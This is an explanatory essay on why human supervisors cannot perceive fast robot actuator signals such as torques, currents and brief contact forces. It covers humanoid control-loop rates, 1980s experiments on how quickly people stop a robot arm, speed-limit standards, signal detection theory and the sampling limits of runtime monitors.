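# Overseeing robot actuator behavior that people cannot perceive

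## How a robot turns a decision into motor commands, and what a supervisor can see of it

A robot moves using actuators. Each actuator is a motor with the electronics that drive it and the gearing that connects it to a joint, and a humanoid robot has a few dozen of them. A computer controls them through a repeating cycle called a control loop, in which it reads the sensors, computes a command and sends it to the motors. On many current robots, this loop runs hundreds or thousands of times a second. Often a human supervisor is responsible for watching the robot and can stop or redirect it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as monitoring combined with intervention. They add that people can intervene only if they recognize that action is needed and have the means to take it.

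Recognizing a problem is the hard part of overseeing actuators. The safety of a movement depends largely on torques (turning forces), motor currents, timing and short-lived contact forces, and a person beside the robot sees the limbs move but almost none of these. A robot's layers run at very different speeds, so the claim in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that real-time monitoring is impossible, because highly autonomous systems typically run faster than people can react, is too broad for a whole robot.

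### From an instruction to a motor current

Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, announced a control system called Helix 02 in January 2026. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot actions. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Figure's newest model, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of its household tasks in homes the robot had never entered. Helix 02 is still a useful example because Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes each of its layers.

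When someone tells the robot to walk to the dishwasher and open it, the top layer, System 2, processes the scene and the words and produces a goal in numerical form. Figure gives no rate for this layer, but the equivalent layer of the company's 2025 model ran at 7 to 9 Hz (cycles per second), according to Figure's *Helix*, so it produced a new goal every 110 to 140 milliseconds. System 1 combines the goal with readings from the cameras, fingertips and joints, and sets a new target for each joint every 5 milliseconds. System 0 tracks those targets while keeping the robot balanced, and issues actuator commands every millisecond.

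System 0 is itself a learned policy, meaning a controller produced by training rather than written by hand. Figure trained this ten-million-parameter network in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and used it to replace 109,504 lines of C++. An engineer can't find a torque cap in the network's parameters the way they could in C++ code, so any firm cap has to be outside the network.

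A joint target is still only a position, and something has to convert it into a torque. Figure does not describe this step for Helix 02. *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) gives a widely used formula for it, which in compact form reads:

$$\tau = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot e$$

Here τ is the torque, e is the joint's target angle minus its measured angle, and ė is the target velocity minus the measured velocity. The stiffness k_p sets how hard the motor pulls toward the target, and k_d sets how strongly it damps the motion. On the H1-2, a humanoid with 27 joints, a network supplies new target angles for the 12 walking joints at 50 Hz, with the target velocity fixed at zero.

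Suppose a joint is at rest with its target 0.2 radians ahead, and its stiffness is set to 100 newton-metres per radian. The formula gives a motor torque of 20 newton-metres. If the joint is free, it moves toward the target and the torque falls as the gap closes. If someone's forearm is in the way, the joint stays put and the motor keeps pushing. If the layer above then moves the target further ahead, the torque rises, but an onlooker still sees no motion.

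The level below the torque command is the motor current, which produces the torque. Figure publishes no rate for this level either, but *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a two-armed robot that the RAI Institute in Massachusetts built to throw, catch and bat baseballs. The robot's motor drives receive commands at 1 kHz (1,000 times a second), correct position and velocity at 4 kHz, and correct the current at 16 kHz. An ordinary video camera, by comparison, takes 30 frames a second.

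| Layer | Rate | Time per cycle | Cycles within one video frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals (first Helix) | 7–9 Hz | 110–140 ms | less than a third of one |
| Joint targets (Helix 02) | 200 Hz | 5 ms | about 7 |
| Actuator commands (Helix 02) | 1 kHz | 1 ms | 33 |
| Position and velocity (AthenaZero) | 4 kHz | 0.25 ms | 133 |
| Motor current (AthenaZero) | 16 kHz | 0.06 ms | 533 |

A supervisor who watches through the robot's own camera may see even less. The camera on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, delivers 15 frames a second according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), so every figure in the last column doubles.

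Hand-written controllers can have this hierarchy of speeds as well as learned ones. The controller in *Whole-Body Control Framework for Humanoid Robots with Heavy Limbs* (2025) accepts a person's input at about 30 Hz, plans at about 100 Hz and computes whole-body commands at about 800 Hz. Some robots take commands slowly enough for a person to more or less follow them. *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) reports that the child-sized Poppy moved jerkily when it received targets more than five times a second, or less than 200 milliseconds apart.

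Limbs are heavy and motors take time to respond, so even a sharper eye could not pick out the movement caused by each 1 kHz command. In a worked example for an illustrative humanoid, *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025) has joints following a varying torque command reasonably well only up to 6 Hz at the hip and 12 Hz at the ankle and wrist. One cycle at 12 Hz takes 83 milliseconds, so visible motion combines the effects of 80 or more commands. A single bad command will therefore barely shift a leg, but quite different sequences of commands can look alike from outside.

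A supervisor can follow the top layer of the hierarchy much more easily. Figure's demonstration of Helix 02 shows the robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes, through 61 separate actions. That is about one action every four seconds, and each involves some 3,900 rounds of actuator commands. Anyone can see a bowl going into the wrong cupboard and say so in time. The pessimism of *Human-controllable AI* therefore fits the lower layers much better than the top one. The video cannot establish how often the lower layers go wrong. Figure released no error rates and did not say how many attempts the footage took, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out.

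### Why a supervisor may not perceive a signal

Speed is only one of four reasons, and it is the only one that slow-motion replay can remedy.

Some events are too brief for a supervisor to see. *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026), which tested automatic reactions to contact on a Franka arm, reports that when a robot arm strikes something, the opening phase of the impact lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds. That is short enough to fit between two frames of ordinary video, and slowing the footage down doesn't add frames. A camera that takes 1,000 frames a second would capture 10 to 20 pictures of this phase, but a supervisor could study them only after the impact.

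Other movements are too small to see. The fingertip sensors on Figure's robot register forces as small as the weight of three grams, about 0.03 newtons, and the robot relies on this sense of touch to pick a single pill out of an organizer. Nobody can see a finger press harder by that amount, and slow-motion video doesn't help because it doesn't enlarge the movement.

Many of the signals inside a robot are invisible to an onlooker. AthenaZero has no force or torque sensors in its joints, so Morgan and colleagues estimate torque from the motor current, which video cannot show at any playback speed. Motor temperature and timing errors are also invisible. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 that had to cross stairs and gaps using laser scanners. In the initial set-up, the scanner data shared a software pipeline with messages about the robot's own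 state, and the delays were substantial. An onlooker might have seen the robot misplace a foot, but not that its controller was working from old data. The engineers cut the delay by sending less scanner data and using shared memory.

The last obstacle is the number of values a supervisor would have to check. Each of AthenaZero's 22 actuators receives five values every millisecond (position, velocity, torque and two gains), or 110,000 values a second in total. Someone reading one value per second would need about 30 hours to read the commands for one second of motion. Even then, they might miss a fault that consists of a mismatch between two joints whose values each look normal.

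These obstacles overlap. High-speed film of a collision shows the arm's rebound, which is otherwise too brief to see, but it does not show how much force the arm exerted on the person or object it hit.

### What a machine can watch on the supervisor's behalf

People monitor such signals through telemetry, the stream of measurements and commands that a robot reports or records. Its content and frequency vary widely. On the Unitree G1's left arm, joint angles, velocities and motor currents arrive 500 times a second but mainboard power only once a second, according to *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026). *Cybersecurity AI* found that the same model of robot sends a report on its overall state to outside servers every 300 seconds. An impact lasting 10 to 20 milliseconds would leave five to ten readings in the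 fastest of these streams and almost certainly nothing in the slowest.

Users do not always know which stream they have. *A Practical Proprioceptive Data Collection Utility for the Unitree GO1* (2026) measured a rate of roughly 50 Hz on a four-legged Unitree robot whose documentation gives no rate. In one recording, the robot's state updated at only 9 Hz. The timestamps came from the logging computer and did not account for the delay between the robot and that computer.

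A runtime monitor is software or hardware that checks such signals while the robot works and raises an alarm or triggers an action. The simplest kind compares a signal with a threshold, a limit it should not cross. Škerlj and Haddadin set theirs at 15 newtons of estimated contact force. Above that limit, the arm stopped following its task and only held up its own weight, so it no longer pressed on whatever it had hit.

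Choosing a threshold always involves a compromise between false alarms and misses, as another task from the same experiments shows. The arm also had to wipe a table with a steady force of 10 newtons. With a threshold of 8 newtons, the monitor would raise a false alarm at every wipe. With a threshold of 60 newtons, normal wiping would not trigger the alarm, but the arm could press on somebody's hand with 40 newtons and the monitor would miss it. A higher threshold also lengthens the detection delay, the time from the start of a contact or fault to the alarm, because the force takes longer to reach the threshold.

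An alarm protects people only once the robot responds to it. With the standard open-source control software, Škerlj and Haddadin measured an average of 210 milliseconds between the request to change controllers and the first new command. Their own version took 0.01 milliseconds. Even so, the force took an average of 122 milliseconds to subside after an unexpected contact, and its initial peak went well above the 15-newton threshold.

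The time available also restricts what a monitor can check. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that checks at the speed of the control loop must take little computation and be fixed before the robot starts, while slower judgments can wait if a fast layer keeps the robot safe in the meantime. The fast checks can miss some errors. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) notes that monitors of system health detect stale sensor data, overheating and calibration drift, but a robot that grasps the wrong cup may not trigger any of them. A person would spot that error at once. Because people and monitors miss different errors, it makes sense to use both and not to expect either to do the other's job.

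### What an oversight guarantee can promise

An oversight guarantee is a promise that some harm will be prevented, bounded, detected in time or reconstructed afterwards, along with the conditions under which the promise holds. Discussions of robot safety often fail to distinguish these promises, though they need different evidence.

Prevention is the strongest guarantee. It means that a specified event does not occur. For example, a safety filter can keep a robot's elbow from turning past a certain angle by blocking every command that would take it there. The guarantee covers only the event that was specified, and it fails if the angle sensor is wrong or the brakes are too weak.

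A bound on harm limits how bad an event can be without preventing it. For collisions, this limit has to be in place beforehand. Morgan and colleagues explain that software can make an arm behave as if it were lighter only after measuring the contact force, so the initial impact depends on the arm's physical inertia. They therefore built AthenaZero so that its effective mass at the hand, the weight a person would feel on impact, is close to a human's and about a tenth of that of conventional arms. This effective mass is a property of the hardware and doesn't depend on supervision.

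Guaranteeing detection within a stated time means guaranteeing an alarm, for example within 5 milliseconds of the contact force passing 15 newtons. The guarantee is of little use without the rates of misses and false alarms, and it does not cover what happens after the alarm.

To intervene, a supervisor has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act, which takes at least a large fraction of a second. The robot then has to reach a safe state. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that human intervention protects little when operators lack the information, time or authority to use it. It adds that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous if the robot is balancing or carrying a load. A stop button therefore guarantees less safety than it appears to, especially on a two-legged robot.

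The most modest promise is that investigators will be able to work out afterwards what the actuators did. This does not protect the first person harmed, but it supports what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behavior over many tasks and then redesign or retrain it. Reconstruction can easily fail, because a log that updates nine times a second, with timestamps from another computer, may not show whether the torque rose before or after contact.

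A supervisor who cannot perceive torques might still rely on any of these guarantees, provided somebody has shown that it holds. For a given actuator hazard on a given robot, the evidence therefore needs to show which guarantees can be stated with specific numbers and conditions, and whether they would still hold if the supervisor noticed nothing.

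## Experiments on how quickly people notice and stop wrong robot motion

In the 1980s, researchers in Japan and the United States timed how quickly people could stop a robot. The main worry then was the safety of technicians who programmed industrial arms at close range. On average, subjects needed between a quarter and half a second to stop an arm that was visibly moving the wrong way. That is quick, but most subjects knew a fault was coming and had little else to do, which is true of few supervisors.

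### What people can see and feel

Perceptual resolution, the smallest or briefest change that a person can notice, depends heavily on the conditions. The most familiar measure for vision is the flicker fusion threshold, the frequency at which a blinking light begins to look steady, defined as the point where observers still notice the flicker half the time. In very bright light, the eye's cone cells can follow flicker up to about 60 Hz, while the rod cells that people rely on in near-darkness can follow it only up to about 15 Hz. The threshold also varies with the strength and color of the flicker, the part of the retina it falls on, and the viewer's age and tiredness. People can sometimes see flicker far above the threshold. When they move their eyes quickly across a light flickering at 2,000 Hz, they can see a row of dots, because successive flashes land on different parts of the retina.

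The eye has no single "frame rate" because its cells respond continuously, and each type blends light over a different length of time. A flicker threshold is the rate above which a repeated change looks steady, not the duration of the shortest event a person can see. People easily see a camera flash that lasts a thousandth of a second or less, though few could tell one flash from two in very quick succession. Likewise, a 20-millisecond jolt in a robot arm may be visible as a twitch if it moves the arm far enough, but an onlooker could not describe the path it took.

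Whether people can see a small movement depends on the angle it spans at the eye. Someone with standard eyesight can resolve detail of about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, which is 0.6 millimetres at a distance of two metres. People notice smaller shifts when there is a stationary edge beside the moving part, but miss larger ones in poor light, at low contrast or when looking slightly to one side of the part. They can also miss a much larger movement if it is very slow, like that of a clock's hour hand.

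Touch is far more sensitive than sight to fast vibration. Fingertips are most sensitive at roughly 200 to 300 Hz, where they can detect movements of less than a thousandth of a millimetre. They are much less sensitive at low frequencies or when only a small patch of skin is in contact. Someone with a hand on a robot's arm may therefore feel a chattering gear that nobody could see, but a supervisor across the room can't feel it.

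### Stopping an arm that goes the wrong way

These thresholds set an outer limit on what a supervisor might notice, but they don't show how long the supervisor would take to act. To measure that, researchers had to put people next to robots. Sugimoto and colleagues did so in Japan in 1984, and *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) describes their experiment. The eleven subjects were seven male students, three women and one person listed only as "aged". Each pressed a button on a teach pendant, the hand-held control for programming a robot, to make the arm rise. Instead, the arm moved toward them, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it.

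Accounts differ on how the subjects stopped the robot. Helander and Karwan write that the subjects released a button they were already holding. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987) write in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* that the subjects pushed a stop button. Releasing a button requires no reach, so if the subjects did that, more of the 0.53 seconds would have been spent noticing and deciding.

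The times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the mean, implied by the reported figure of 1.42 seconds for two standard deviations above the mean. In 1.42 seconds, an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels about 20 cm. The Japanese argument was that a programmer's face would be 20 to 30 cm from the arm, so almost anyone who tried to stop it at that speed would succeed. With only eleven subjects, the slow end of the range is a rough estimate.

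Helander, Karwan and Etherton ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each trial, the men watched a robot arm travel to a target position and back 20 to 30 times. On three randomly chosen trips, the arm went past the target and the men had to hit a palm button. They had practised on two such overruns beforehand.

| Arm speed | Approximate reaction time | Mean overrun |
|---|---|---|
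| 15 cm/s | 400 ms | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 310 ms | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

Tripling the arm's speed less than doubled the overrun, because the men reacted sooner to a faster arm. Helander and colleagues attribute this to faster overruns being easier to perceive. Slowing a robot down still reduces the overrun, but by less than the change in speed alone would suggest.

The team found that overrun rose linearly with speed. A line through the slowest and fastest results puts the overrun at about 3.5 cm plus the distance the arm covers in 0.16 seconds. This may mean that the men had to see the arm go 3 or 4 cm too far before they reacted, whatever its speed. If so, an arm that strayed by only 2 cm might not have prompted anyone to press the button, and a fault in one actuator may well shift a limb by less than that. Nine men and four speeds are too few to settle whether this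 interpretation is right.

The measured overruns also roughly equal speed multiplied by reaction time, which leaves no distance for braking. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, treats stopping time as the sum of the human's time, the controller's time and the braking time. Braking time could be considerable for a heavy or fast arm. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the international safety standard of the period, warns that nobody can adequately determine where a robot will come to rest after an emergency stop, because of its kinetic energy.

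The quickest average reaction, 250 milliseconds, is more than ten times as long as the opening phase of the impacts that Škerlj and Haddadin studied. A person therefore cannot soften a blow once it has begun, though they can prevent a contact that they see coming or release someone whom the arm has pinned.

### How long the hand takes

Part of the reaction time is the time the hand takes to reach the button, which a designer can shorten. Collins (1989) measured this time for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 stood behind a plywood barrier and watched a General Electric arm repeat a task. Each kept three fingers on a touch pad until the arm moved erratically, then let go and pressed an emergency stop button. Collins tested ten button positions on the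 pendant and two button sizes, half an inch and one inch across.

The timer started when the fingers left the pad, so it did not measure the time needed to notice the fault. Average reach times ranged from 0.110 seconds for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a small one on the left side. The larger button was faster at all ten positions. At 25 cm/s, the arm travels about 1.5 cm less with the best arrangement than with the worst. This improvement costs very little, but it is small compared with the difference of roughly 20 cm between a slow responder and an average one in Sugimoto's data.

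### A model of noticing, deciding and reaching

Helander and colleagues wanted to predict the whole reaction from its parts, and wrote it as a sum:

$$T = T_p + T_d + T_m$$

The person's response consists of the time to perceive the movement and recognize it as potentially dangerous (T_p), the time to decide (T_d), and the time to move the hand (T_m). An arm at distance d approaching at speed v leaves the person d/v seconds to respond, so an arm 30 cm away moving at 25 cm/s leaves 1.2 seconds. The person is injured if they respond too late or wrongly decide that nothing is amiss, and the total risk is the sum of the probabilities of these two errors.

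For perception, they proposed a curve:

$$T_p = I_p + K_p\,e^{-(\lambda-\delta)}$$

The variable λ measures how easy the movement is to see. It combines the arm's speed, its size, its contrast with the background and the demands of the operator's other tasks. Below the threshold δ, nobody could reasonably expect the operator to notice the movement, for instance because their back is turned. Perception takes longest at the threshold, perhaps 300 milliseconds, and the time falls toward a floor of perhaps 50 milliseconds as the movement becomes more obvious. The team left the weights in λ for later experiments to determine, and expected the effect of the operator's other tasks to be the hardest to estimate.

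The hand movement follows Fitts' law, a well-tested rule that people take longer to reach targets that are farther away or smaller:

$$T_m = I_m \log_2\!\left(\frac{D}{S} + 0.5\right)$$

D is the distance to the button, S is its size, and I_m is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. A hand 20 cm from a 2.5 cm button would need 0.22 to 0.37 seconds to reach it. Collins's subjects were faster because their fingers were already on the pendant.

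The decision is the part of the model most relevant to oversight. Helander and colleagues model it with signal detection theory, which describes how an observer separates a signal (here, a dangerous movement) from noise (safe movements). Safe and dangerous movements both vary in how alarming they look, and the two ranges overlap. The observer stops the robot whenever a movement looks more alarming than some criterion. Raising the criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, as raising a monitor's threshold does.

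The theory keeps two quantities apart. One is sensitivity, written d′, the distance between the averages of the two ranges in units of their spread. Better lighting or training can raise it. The other is the criterion, whose best setting is

$$\beta = \frac{1-p}{p}\,g$$

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous and g expresses how much is at stake in decisions about safe movements relative to dangerous ones. The rarer the faults, the stronger the evidence an observer should demand before pressing the button. Management can change g through instructions and feedback. Helander and colleagues point out that if there is pressure to keep the production line moving, the operator may set the criterion too high and let a dangerous movement pass.

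If a supervisor cannot perceive a torque or current, d′ is zero and the ranges for safe and dangerous movements coincide. A supervisor who stopped half of the dangerous movements would then also stop half of the safe ones, whatever criterion they used. Instructions, discipline and a better stop button would not help, because they do not separate the ranges.

### Failing to notice

Average reaction times leave out anyone who never reacts. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) argued that the real question might be whether technicians, who had much else to attend to, would notice an unexpected movement at all.

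*A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast with Human Decision* (1988) also used NIOSH's General Electric arm, and was designed to count missed movements as well as time responses. Its nine subjects were male volunteers aged 20 to 30 who did not program or maintain robots for a living. The abstract gives no miss rate. Counting misses was still an advance, because the average reaction time for successful stops can be short even when a person misses one fault in four.

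*A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot motion* (Beauchamp, 1989) came closer to the conditions of a real workplace. The nine subjects, four of whom were industrial workers, did another task while they monitored the arm. Beauchamp varied the demands of that task, the arm's speed, the lighting, the noise, the contrast between the arm and its background, and whether the unexpected motion began in the center or at the edge of the subject's view.

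The arm traveled farther before the subjects stopped it when it moved faster, when their other task was more complex, and when the motion began at the edge of their view. Lighting of 10 lux, which is very dim for a workplace, also increased this distance, but above 100 lux extra light made no difference. The results suggested that dim light and poor contrast had a larger effect at higher speeds. A simple reaction time measured in good light, with the arm straight ahead, therefore leaves out several things that slow people down at work.

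People also misjudge how much time they have. Helander and Karwan describe experiments in which Nagamachi asked subjects to stand at the closest distance they considered safe while an arm approached. When the arm moved at 46 cm/s, the median distance was 19.5 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.42 seconds. At 14 cm/s, the median was only 1.3 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.09 seconds. Nobody in any of the stopping experiments reacted anywhere near that fast. The slow arm seemed so harmless that people stood too close to benefit from its lower speed, and they had less time to react than with the fast arm.

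In another of Nagamachi's experiments, the robot dropped a part under its arm and paused, and subjects rated the danger of picking the part up. They rated pauses of three or four seconds completely safe at every speed. Nagamachi considered this a mistake and thought the robot should have been off. Helander and Karwan caution that students in a university laboratory may have felt encouraged to call the pauses safe, and that workers facing a real machine might have answered differently.

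Sugimoto and Kawaguchi listed five reasons why a robot arm might stop: an emergency halt, a pause, a malfunction, a wait for a software condition, or the end of the job. They found that operators had difficulty telling these apart. An arm waiting for a software condition may start again at any moment, and its appearance doesn't show this.

### Where the 25 cm/s limit came from

These experiments were run to decide how fast a robot may move while someone is programming it nearby. By the mid-1980s, several bodies had given different answers. The Robotic Industries Association's American standard of 1986 set a maximum slow speed of 25 cm/s (10 inches per second) and required that no single foreseeable malfunction push an axis beyond it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed the same figure, and OSHA (1987), the US workplace safety regulator, repeated it in its guidance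 to inspectors and employers. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, had a draft standard of 15 cm/s (6 inches per second), based on industry experience and foreign recommendations.

Japan's guidance recommended 14 cm/s as the automatic setting but let workers choose speeds up to 50 cm/s. Helander and Karwan say this leaves the reader somewhat perplexed about what the guidance requires.

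Helander and colleagues could trace only one of these numbers, 14 cm/s, to an experiment on people, and they called the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary". Helander and Karwan add that members of the relevant American committees recognized this. Etherton, who co-authored the paper that called the limit arbitrary, described 25 cm/s that same year as a speed at which people could recognize a hazard and react to it. The two statements are compatible, since a committee can choose a limit with human reactions in mind without having measurements that support that exact number.

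Sugimoto's reaction times give some idea of what is at stake in the choice. Without any allowance for braking, the arm would travel the following distances:

| Arm speed | Average response (0.53 s) | Slow response (1.42 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cm/s (Japanese automatic setting) | 7 cm | 20 cm |
| 17 cm/s (Beauchamp's proposal) | 9 cm | 24 cm |
| 25 cm/s (American and ISO limit) | 13 cm | 36 cm |
| 50 cm/s (Japanese upper limit) | 27 cm | 71 cm |

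If the programmer's face is 20 to 30 cm away, a person with average reactions can stop an arm moving at 25 cm/s in time, but someone who reacts slowly cannot. Beauchamp reached a similar conclusion from a statistical model of the overruns, using the same assumption about distance, and recommended that robots without a dead-man switch move no faster than 17 cm/s near people. A dead-man switch lets the robot move only while someone holds the switch, so a person who is startled and lets go will stop the robot.

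ISO adopted the 25 cm/s figure regardless. Its 1992 standard says that reduced speed should not exceed this figure and is intended to give people enough time to withdraw or stop the robot. ISO adds that the acceptable speed depends on the robot's force and the layout of the installation, so a robot could comply with the limit and still be too fast. The standard also allowed designers to deactivate the enabling device, a form of dead-man switch, at or below reduced speed, although a person inside the safeguarded space still had to hold down a control to move the arm. This control probably protects people better than the speed limit does, because a frightened person doesn't have to find a button to stop the arm.

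According to a user's post on a robot maker's forum, *Reduced-speed in collaborative mode*, the 2025 edition of the standard still defines reduced speed as no more than 250 mm/s.

### Waiting for a fault that hardly ever comes

The stopping experiments almost certainly make real supervisors look quicker to react than they are, mostly because the subjects were expecting trouble. Collins told his subjects that the robot was newly installed and prone to a large number of malfunctions, and gave them 20 practice stops followed by 60 recorded ones. In the Helander team's pilot, about one movement in eight was a fault. Sugimoto's subjects, who had reason to think the arm would rise, took longer on average than the Helander team's subjects did at any speed, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute this to surprise alone.

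Helander and Karwan recognized that frequent faults soon stop being unexpected, so a proper test of decisions would need long sessions with rare, carefully randomized signals. They outlined such an experiment but did not run it.

Their own visit to a factory suggests how rare the signals can be. The company used three robots to weld frames for computer cabinets, and had owned the first since December 1979. The operators reported no accidents and one close call, when the power was disrupted during programming and an arm suddenly moved downward. An operator came close to the arm 30 times a day to clean the welding tip. At that rate, 10,000 approaches would take more than a year of working days.

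The team's decision model can show what such rarity might do. Suppose that dangerous movements stand out fairly well (a d′ of 3) and that missing one is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary stop. An ideal observer would set the criterion exactly at β. Real observers tend to adjust less than they should, which Helander and colleagues describe with the formula

$$x_c = m\beta + (1-m)$$

where x_c is the criterion a person actually uses and m runs from 0, for someone who does not adjust at all, to 1 for the ideal observer. The calculation below compares the fault rate of a laboratory trial with a much lower one. It is an illustration with chosen values, not a measurement.

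| Observer | Faults | Dangerous movements missed | Safe movements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (m = 1) | 3 in 25 | 1% | 26% |
| Ideal (m = 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 51% | 0.12% |
| Partly adjusting (m = 0.5) | 3 in 25 | 4% | 10% |
| Partly adjusting (m = 0.5) | 1 in 10,000 | 42% | 0.25% |

The same person, watching the same kind of movement, goes from catching nearly all of the faults to missing about half. This drop is not due to tiredness or boredom, which would reduce detection further on a long watch. Psychologists have known since their studies of radar operators in the 1940s that people detect fewer rare signals as a session goes on. The robot experiments can't be used to estimate the size of this further loss, because none of them kept people waiting for hours.

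Real supervisors might do better than laboratory subjects because they know their machine and could be hurt by it, whereas Collins's subjects stood behind a barrier out of the arm's reach. But a workplace can also lack advantages that the laboratory provided. At the welding factory, Helander and Karwan noted that the operator could not reach the emergency stop from the position used for cleaning the tip. The company's two types of robot also had different pendants and patterns of movement, which confused the operators.

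The evidence has always been limited. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) identified 11 studies of human performance with robots. The main stopping-time experiments each tested nine to twelve people, most of them young men.

### Video delay, warning aids and trust

All of these people were in the same room as the robot. A supervisor working over a video link sees the fault late, and the stop command takes time to travel back. Even if the person reacts as quickly, a round-trip delay of 200 milliseconds adds 5 cm to the overrun at 25 cm/s, increasing it from about 7.5 to 12.5 cm. A 15-frame-a-second camera like the one on the Unitree G1 can add up to 67 milliseconds more, or 1.7 cm. These figures are optimistic, because a small or grainy picture would also lower λ in the team's model, so the person would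 take longer to perceive the fault.

Signals that people cannot perceive would have to be translated into ones they can. A display might overlay joint torques on the supervisor's view of the robot, a speaker might turn motor current into a tone, or a wristband might vibrate when a contact force rises. In signal detection theory, such an aid would raise d′ above zero, which instruction cannot do. Etherton suggested in 1987 that warning devices and training might bring improvements. NIOSH's *Consent to be in a Research Study*, a form for volunteers, describes a more recent experiment that compares how effectively different robot interfaces and types of message communicate safety information. The stopping-time experiments included no such aids, so they do not show how much a tone or an overlay would improve detection. An aid could also make matters worse if it draws the supervisor's attention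 away from the arm, as Beauchamp's more complex tasks did.

Recent work on people and robots has focused on how safe people feel. In *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* (Haney, Ammons and Choi, 2025), 56 people shared a table with a simulated arm in virtual reality. The arm moved at 60, 120 or 180 degrees a second. At the slowest setting, a single joint swinging the medium-sized arm at full stretch would move its tip at 89 cm/s, more than three times the old slow-speed limit. At that speed, the tip would travel 47 cm in the average response time from Sugimoto's experiment.

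This hardly troubled the participants. On a six-level scale, average fear rose from 1.18 at the slowest speed to 1.67 at the fastest, while trust fell from 90.5% to 89.2%. Trust also grew and surprise faded over the 27 trials, which took about 16 seconds each. The experiment included no faults, so it cannot show whether people who trusted the robot would have missed them. It does suggest that people quickly come to rely on a robot that behaves well, whereas Collins put his subjects in the opposite state of mind.

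Haney, Ammons and Choi, in *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot* (2026), found average trust above 91% with a wheeled warehouse robot too. Trust was slightly lower at 0.5 m/s than at 1 m/s, so a slower robot does not necessarily seem more reliable. The two samples match in size, sex, average age and work experience. They are probably the same 56 people, so the second result should not be counted as fully independent evidence.

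Frequent false alarms would erode this trust and might give supervisors good reason to ignore the warning system. If a monitor catches 99% of dangerous movements and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, and one movement in 10,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in 100 is real. If a missed fault is again 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, ignoring an alarm and obeying it have almost the same expected loss. Pressure to keep production going then makes ignoring the alarm the easier choice. Checking hundreds of times a second makes the problem worse, because each check can raise another false alarm.

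Letting the monitor stop the robot by itself would spare the supervisor this decision and save the quarter to half a second a person takes to react. But at the rates in this example, false alarms would still stop the robot about 100 times in every 10,000 movements, and whoever had to restart it would soon want to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off.

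## What theory says a monitor can detect in sampled signals

A runtime monitor can react in less than the quarter of a second a person needs, and its performance doesn't decline over a long shift. But it works from samples, which are measurements taken at separate moments, and every sample contains some noise. This limits what any software can work out from telemetry, and what an investigator can work out from the same record later.

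### What happens between samples

The four-legged Unitree robot mentioned earlier reported its state at roughly 50 Hz, or once every 20 milliseconds. If a contact force on such a robot lasted 10 milliseconds and began at a random moment, the record would catch it about half the time, because the force lasts half as long as the interval between samples. At 9 Hz, the rate in one of that robot's recordings, the chance falls to 9%. At 1 kHz, the record would contain about ten samples of the force.

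If the pulse recurs at random times, the log will probably catch it eventually. The chance of catching at least one of ten pulses is 99.9%. But if the same clock drives the control loop and the log, a pulse that recurs exactly every 20 milliseconds will fall either in every gap or in none, so repetition doesn't improve the chance of catching it.

Sampling can also record a movement that never happened. If a joint vibrates at 60 Hz and is sampled at 50 Hz, it completes 1.2 cycles between samples. At each sample, the vibration is a fifth of a cycle further on, just as it would be if the joint were swinging at 10 Hz. Engineers call this aliasing. The apparent frequency is the distance from the true frequency to the nearest multiple of the sampling rate, so vibrations at 40, 90 and 110 Hz would also appear as 10 Hz, and one at 50 Hz would look like a constant offset.

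A false 10 Hz movement can look real because some robot joints can move that fast. An investigator might blame the balance controller for a wobble caused by a worn gear.

The samples describe a signal completely only if all its frequencies lie below half the sampling rate, which is 25 Hz for a monitor that samples at 50 Hz. An anti-aliasing filter must remove higher frequencies before sampling, because a 60 Hz vibration and a 10 Hz one can produce identical samples. Software that reduces a 1 kHz stream to 50 Hz by keeping every twentieth value needs such a filter too. Filter quality matters because a plain average over 20 milliseconds still lets through about 16% of a 60 Hz vibration, which then appears as a weak 10 Hz wobble.

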